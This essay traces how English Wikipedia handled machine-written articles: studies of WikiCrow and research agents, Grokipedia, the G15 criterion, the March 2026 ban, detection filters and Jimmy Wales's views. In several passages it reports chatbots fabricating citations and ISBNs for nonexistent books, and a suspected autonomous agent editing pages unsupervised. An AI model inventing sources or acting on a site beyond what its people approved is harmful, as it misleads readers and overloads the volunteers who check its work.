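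Illingworth estimates that it takes two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it. At that rate, checking an article with 40 cited sentences would take between 80 minutes and nearly seven hours. Even then, the editor may know only that the sources don't support the claims, not whether the claims are true. Wiki Education found that most of the edits it reverted had seemed acceptable at first glance, and that cleaning up took far longer than the contributors had probably spent on the articles. Its mid-2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), still described such unsupported claims as frequent.

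### Systems built to write encyclopedia articles

A program designed for the job can do much better than a student with a chatbot. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, built WikiCrow to write Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. It searches for papers, follows their citations to find more, ranks the passages, and has a model summarize each good passage and score its relevance. It then writes the article from the best summaries. If it has found too little, it can search again.

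Researchers generated 240 articles on genes that already had a full Wikipedia article. They drew 375 statements from the generated and Wikipedia articles, shuffled them, and had experts grade them without knowing which set each came from.

| Share of statements | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

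A 2024 system did better than human editors on the standard that Wales accused ChatGPT of failing, at about $4.50 an article. The result gives a rough human baseline, which the Wiki Education review lacks. People's citations failed for about a quarter of the statements on genes, which is far less than nearly every cited sentence.

Genes are a favourable subject, however, because they have a large and orderly scientific literature, unlike a village church or a minor politician. The grading also did not measure what either set of articles left out, which was another of Wales's complaints. And the success came from the whole system rather than from the language model alone. Skarlinski and colleagues expected that GPT-4 by itself would still hallucinate at high rates when asked to write Wikipedia articles.

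*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of subjects than earlier work. It tested research agents by having them write on the subjects of 100 recent Wikipedia "Good Articles" from 15 categories, which reviewers had checked against the site's quality standards. According to a grading model, the cited source supported about 67% of statements for the best two agents. No agent included more than 31% of the facts in the Wikipedia article. This matches Wales's November 2023 comment that GPT-4 left a lot out, although an agent may also have included good material that Wikipedia lacks.

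The 67% is higher than the 61.5% that Wikipedia's gene articles scored in the WikiCrow study, but the two studies covered different subjects and used different graders. The main results include no such score for the Good Articles. The 67% may be too low, because the grader could not always open paywalled pages. Outright contradictions between a statement and its source were much rarer, at 3% to 7%. Wang and colleagues collected the agents' articles in December 2025, so newer systems may do better.

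In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a public encyclopedia written by AI. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that it has many more citations than Wikipedia and that the cited sources vary widely in quality. Some citations lead to conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok. These conversations exist, so a check for invented sources would not flag them, but a chatbot's answer is not the reliable published source that verifiability requires.

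## Wikipedia editors' rules on machine-written text, 2022 to 2026

Wikipedia also has articles that a program wrote, and they are much older than Grokipedia. In 2002 a bot called rambot turned United States census data into short articles about towns, cities and counties, and most articles on those places began this way. Wikipedia still allows bots if people approve and supervise them. There was little risk of invented facts in rambot's articles, because it only put existing figures into sentences. Editors had no rule for ChatGPT, which could write about any subject without being given data.

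Wikipedia editors began experimenting with ChatGPT within a week of its release. On 6 December 2022, almost four months before the *Evening Standard* published its interview with Wales, the long-time editor Richard Knipel created an article called "Artwork title" from a ChatGPT draft. Another editor tried the same early version on "weaponized incompetence", which means doing a job badly to avoid being asked again. ChatGPT produced a decent overview but fabricated the citations.

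That winter an editor also started the page *Using neural network language models on Wikipedia*, which said AI might "either massively improve or disrupt" the site. The editor wanted research to inform any policy, and said that only humans had written the page.

### Why the first proposals failed

Some editors wanted a ban, citing fake references, plausible falsehoods, promotional prose, bias and the risk of libel or copyright infringement. Others thought the existing rules were enough, since the verifiability rule already forbids invented references. Knipel and Andrew Lih, another veteran, feared that Wikipedia was losing the boldness of its early years and would resist the new tools by reflex. Some experienced editors already found ChatGPT useful for starting drafts, and in 2023 the community considered a ban too harsh, given the work ChatGPT could save.

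The case for relying on existing rules is reasonable, but it assumes that editors can keep up with the volume of bad text. Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby and became the most prominent advocate of restrictions, conceded that humans write bad content too, "but certainly not at the same rate". An editor who needs an hour to check an article can handle one bad article a day but not thirty.

From 2023, editors drafted several texts on language models. One, the "Large language model policy", would have required editors to check a model's output by hand and disclose that they had used it. Editors usually decide such matters in a request for comment (RfC), a formal discussion where they argue for and against a proposal and a closer judges whether there is consensus. This proposal failed because there was no consensus.

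Maiberg (2025), in *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, reports two reasons Lebleu later gave for why early attempts of this kind had struggled. Most editors opposed AI content but disagreed about what to do, and they could rarely be certain that a model had written a given text. The second problem is especially bad for a disclosure rule, because careful editors will obey it but nobody can prove that a careless editor who says nothing used a chatbot.

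### Cleanup and speedy deletion

In 2023 a group of editors, including Lebleu, founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and remove bad AI text. The amount of such text is uncertain. Miguel García, a former Wikimedia member from Spain, said in 2024 that AI-written articles had peaked when ChatGPT came out and had since levelled off. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had helped create about 5% of some 3,000 English articles from August 2024, or roughly 150. Some were on harmless subjects, but others promoted a business or a political cause.

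By the summer of 2025, one reviewer of new articles was complaining of a non-stop flood of terrible drafts. Deleting an article normally takes a week of discussion. Under speedy deletion, one editor flags a page and an administrator removes it without discussion if it meets one of a list of grounds. The list already covered gibberish and pure advertising. In August 2025, editors added criterion G15, for pages that a language model wrote and no human reviewed.

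Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing says that G15 is limited to three indicators, chosen because they are the hardest to dispute. The first is text that the chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or a remark about its last training update. The second is citations to works or links that don't exist. The third is citations that have nothing to do with the subject, such as a paper about a beetle cited in an article on computer science.

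G15 lets administrators look for signs of neglect, so they don't have to guess from the prose style whether a chatbot wrote an article. Lebleu argued that somebody who leaves the chatbot's greeting in an article has probably not checked the rest, and that the article is "about as useful as white noise".

However, G15 misses the most common fault. When Wiki Education checked articles that its detector had flagged, only 7% had invented sources, while more than two-thirds cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information attributed to them. An article with this more common fault can pass all three of G15's tests. Lebleu called the criterion a "band-aid" and expected to keep seeing plenty of AI text that it did not cover. They still valued it as a formal statement against unreviewed AI text. Earlier, smaller rules had covered AI images, drafts and discussion comments.

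In October 2025, Bri, Soni and HaeB reported in *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away* that more editors were losing their editing rights over LLM use. The article appeared in *The Signpost*, a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write.

### The ban of March 2026

On 24 November 2025 editors adopted a short guideline on new articles. The guideline, reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), described language models as useful tools that nonetheless "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". It left an obvious gap, because somebody could still paste ten generated paragraphs into an existing article.

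According to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, many editors saw this guideline as a placeholder. A proposal to replace it with a more substantial one failed, but editors reached a consensus for better rules in the same spirit. Lebleu then proposed another text, written with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, and editors accepted it on 20 March 2026.

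404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes the rule's main sentence: "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". The stated reason is that such text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. There are two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, provided they review the edits before adopting them and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, though Quartz adds that they must know the original language well enough to check the result.

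Both exceptions carry some risk of failed verification. The rule warns that a model may go beyond a request for copyedits and change the meaning until the cited source no longer supports the sentence. 404 Media had also reported on models introducing errors into translations. In both cases, the editor can compare the model's version line by line with a text written by a person, which isn't possible with a newly generated article.

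404 Media reported the vote as 40 to 2, while other reports gave 44 to 2. Adair's "more than 40 editors" fits either count. Support was above 95% in both versions, and the editor who closes a discussion is supposed to weigh arguments rather than just count votes. Forty-odd people are a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's regular editors, but its rules are usually made this way, and anyone who wants to take part can.

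Lebleu said a ban that had seemed too harsh in 2023 passed easily because "cautious optimism" had turned into worry as more and more reports to administrators concerned language models and editors could no longer keep up. There was also a new kind of contributor, the AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks on its own. In early March a suspected bot named TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited other pages. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and so do far more damage than a person with a chatbot.

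Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, liked the ban's clarity, since editors had long frowned on LLM text without an official rule. Barkeep49, who had written an early essay on the challenges AI would bring, approved of the ban because it still acknowledged that the models have uses. He also hoped readers would come to see the advantages of an encyclopedia written by humans. David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, thought the rule was not strict enough.

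The ban applies only to the English Wikipedia, though the German one had adopted a similar policy shortly before. It does not affect Wikipedia's other automated tools. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the aim as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". That description is slightly inaccurate, because the site has articles about towns written by a bot called rambot and permits machine translation.

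### Detecting text that people don't admit to

The ban does not help editors recognize machine-written text. Under Wikipedia's guidance, style alone is not enough to act on, because some people naturally write like a language model. Quartz reports that reviewers should look at whether the text meets the content rules and at the contributor's record. In a disputed case, a reviewer therefore still has to check the sources, as the editors who opposed new rules had said all along. The ban makes more difference when somebody admits to using a chatbot or leaves clear traces of one, because reviewers can then object to the whole text without first finding the false sentences in it.

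Editors keep a long list of such traces, including "moreover", curly quotation marks, too many dashes and scenery always described as "breathtaking". Smallbones, Bri and Kolbe (2025) noted in *US Congress probes, mayor whitewashed, AI stinks* that the magazine *Fast Company* had recommended the list to people who wanted to disguise their AI writing. Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing warns editors that removing only these surface signs may leave the deeper problems in place and make them harder to find.

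Software now does some of the searching for machine-written text. Wikipedia's edit filter compares each edit with a set of conditions and logs the edits that match. On 5 December 2025 it gained a check for possible AI-generated text, and on 16 September 2026 another for citations that may have come from a chatbot. On 24 September the English Wikipedia switched on LLM Paste Check, which warns people who paste text containing hidden data from one of the major chatbots. The other language editions got it on 8 October.

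The paste check will probably work best on newcomers who don't know the rule, since it reaches them before they publish. It can't do much about someone who retypes the text or removes the hidden data. It also can't detect failed verification, because a false sentence that cites a real source may contain no trace of its origin.

### Wales and the draft that reviewers declined four times

By the time Wales made his suggestion in the summer of 2025, editors had already opposed one AI project. In June the Wikimedia Foundation, on whose board he sits, announced a two-week trial of AI-generated summaries at the top of articles. Two editors replied simply "Yuck". Another argued that human editors make mistakes too, but that these even out across a large community, whereas the summaries would fill the most prominent place on the page with text that came from a single unreliable contributor and that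 nobody could edit. The Foundation paused the trial a day later.

In July Wales posted on his user talk page about a draft article on Howard Ellis Cox Jr. Reviewers had declined it four times in five years, and Smallbones and colleagues found that all four had used identical wording from the same template. A forum post by brucethemoose, which quotes 404 Media's report at length, includes much of what Wales wrote. Wales complained that somebody had tried to improve the draft and received the same form letter again, which "might as well be 'Computer says no'". A human had sent the letter using a script called AFCH.

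Wales wanted to help but could not tell what the rejection referred to, so he gave the page to ChatGPT and asked for advice. The reply seemed "pretty good" to him. He wondered whether AFCH could give newcomers this kind of advice instead of a generic template. He said a carefully written human response would be better, but the volunteers had too many drafts to deal with.

Editors found serious mistakes in the ChatGPT reply. It recommended press releases from Harvard Business School as sources, although Wikipedia does not count them as independent and they cannot help show that a subject deserves an article. It also muddled three basic policies: notability, which determines whether a subject gets an article; verifiability; and due weight, which governs how much space an article gives to majority and minority views.

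In the passage that brucethemoose quotes, ChatGPT suggested that the article cite a source "that isn't included in the draft". Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025) changed this to "non-existent sources", a much more serious charge. A source missing from a draft can still be real, and suggesting it may even be good advice.

One editor objected that if the advice was wrong even 5% of the time, newcomers would learn a distorted version of the policies and repeat the mistakes on other pages. If a reply makes ten points about policy and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of newcomers will get at least one wrong point. Newcomers are also the people least able to notice a mistake, and even Wales, who had helped to shape Wikipedia's principles, called the flawed reply pretty good.

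His complaint was still fair. A writer learns almost nothing from four identical refusals, and the editors' objections did not help the next person to get the template. A commenter on Slashdot suggested that Wales had probably asked ChatGPT about the policies without giving it their text, and that a model that could look up the policy pages would do better. brucethemoose similarly thought that a general-purpose model lacked context the reader assumed it had. Looking up the policy on press releases might well have prevented the mix-up over them, since that policy is explicit. But the episode involved one draft and one reply from a 2025 model, so it is poor evidence of what a purpose-built tool could do now.

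Wales continued to suggest AI for supporting tasks, such as summarizing long discussions for editors who join late, but he remained firmly against having it write articles. Soon after Grokipedia appeared in October 2025, he told a CNBC conference in New York that ChatGPT and all the other models were "not good enough to write wiki entries", Tech Digest reported. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Cofounder Slams Elon Musk's Grokipedia As 'Thumb On The Scales'* quotes him telling The Verge that he used language models a lot and saw hallucination "all the time".

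In June 2026, Wales told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia would not let AI edit articles directly, and he still called hallucination "very, very bad". He saw a use for agents that alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, according to TechCentral.ie. In August he told Fortune that AI could support parts of the process but that "at the level of final authorship, the error rate is still too high", though he gave no figure.

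Wales described a case from the German Wikipedia in which a new contributor added book references with wrong ISBNs (book identification numbers). At first this looked like careless typing. The last digit of an ISBN is calculated from the others, so an invented number usually fails the same check as a mistyped one. Editors eventually realized that the books did not exist. The contributor had asked an AI tool for references and did not know it could make them up. They apologized and kept their account, though Wales said they would have lost it if they had carried on.

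### Did Wales influence the rules?

Wales told Fortune that "we don't allow AI to be used to write Wikipedia articles" because models get obscure subjects wrong. The volunteers probably did not adopt this rule on his advice, though he had made the same complaint in Lisbon in 2023. An editor had caught ChatGPT fabricating citations before Wales gave any of his interviews that year. The community rejected a ban as too harsh in the same year that he was calling the chatbot's articles terrible, and adopted one more than two years later.

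The accounts of the rule changes don't give Wales a part in them either. Maiberg, Adair and *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* never mention him, and Lebleu attributes the changes to the volume of bad text and the strain on reviewers. This is only weak evidence that he had no influence, because a news report can easily leave out an argument that somebody made in a long discussion. A proposal or closing statement that cited his interviews would be good evidence of influence, but none of these reports mentions one. Editors' response to his 2025 suggestion also shows that they don't defer to him on AI.

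Wales may have had some effect that is harder to trace, such as making newcomers warier of chatbots. People at Wikipedia more clearly influenced him. His complaint at CogX that ChatGPT cannot trace its information came from their own trials, and volunteers wrote the policies he summarized for Fridman.
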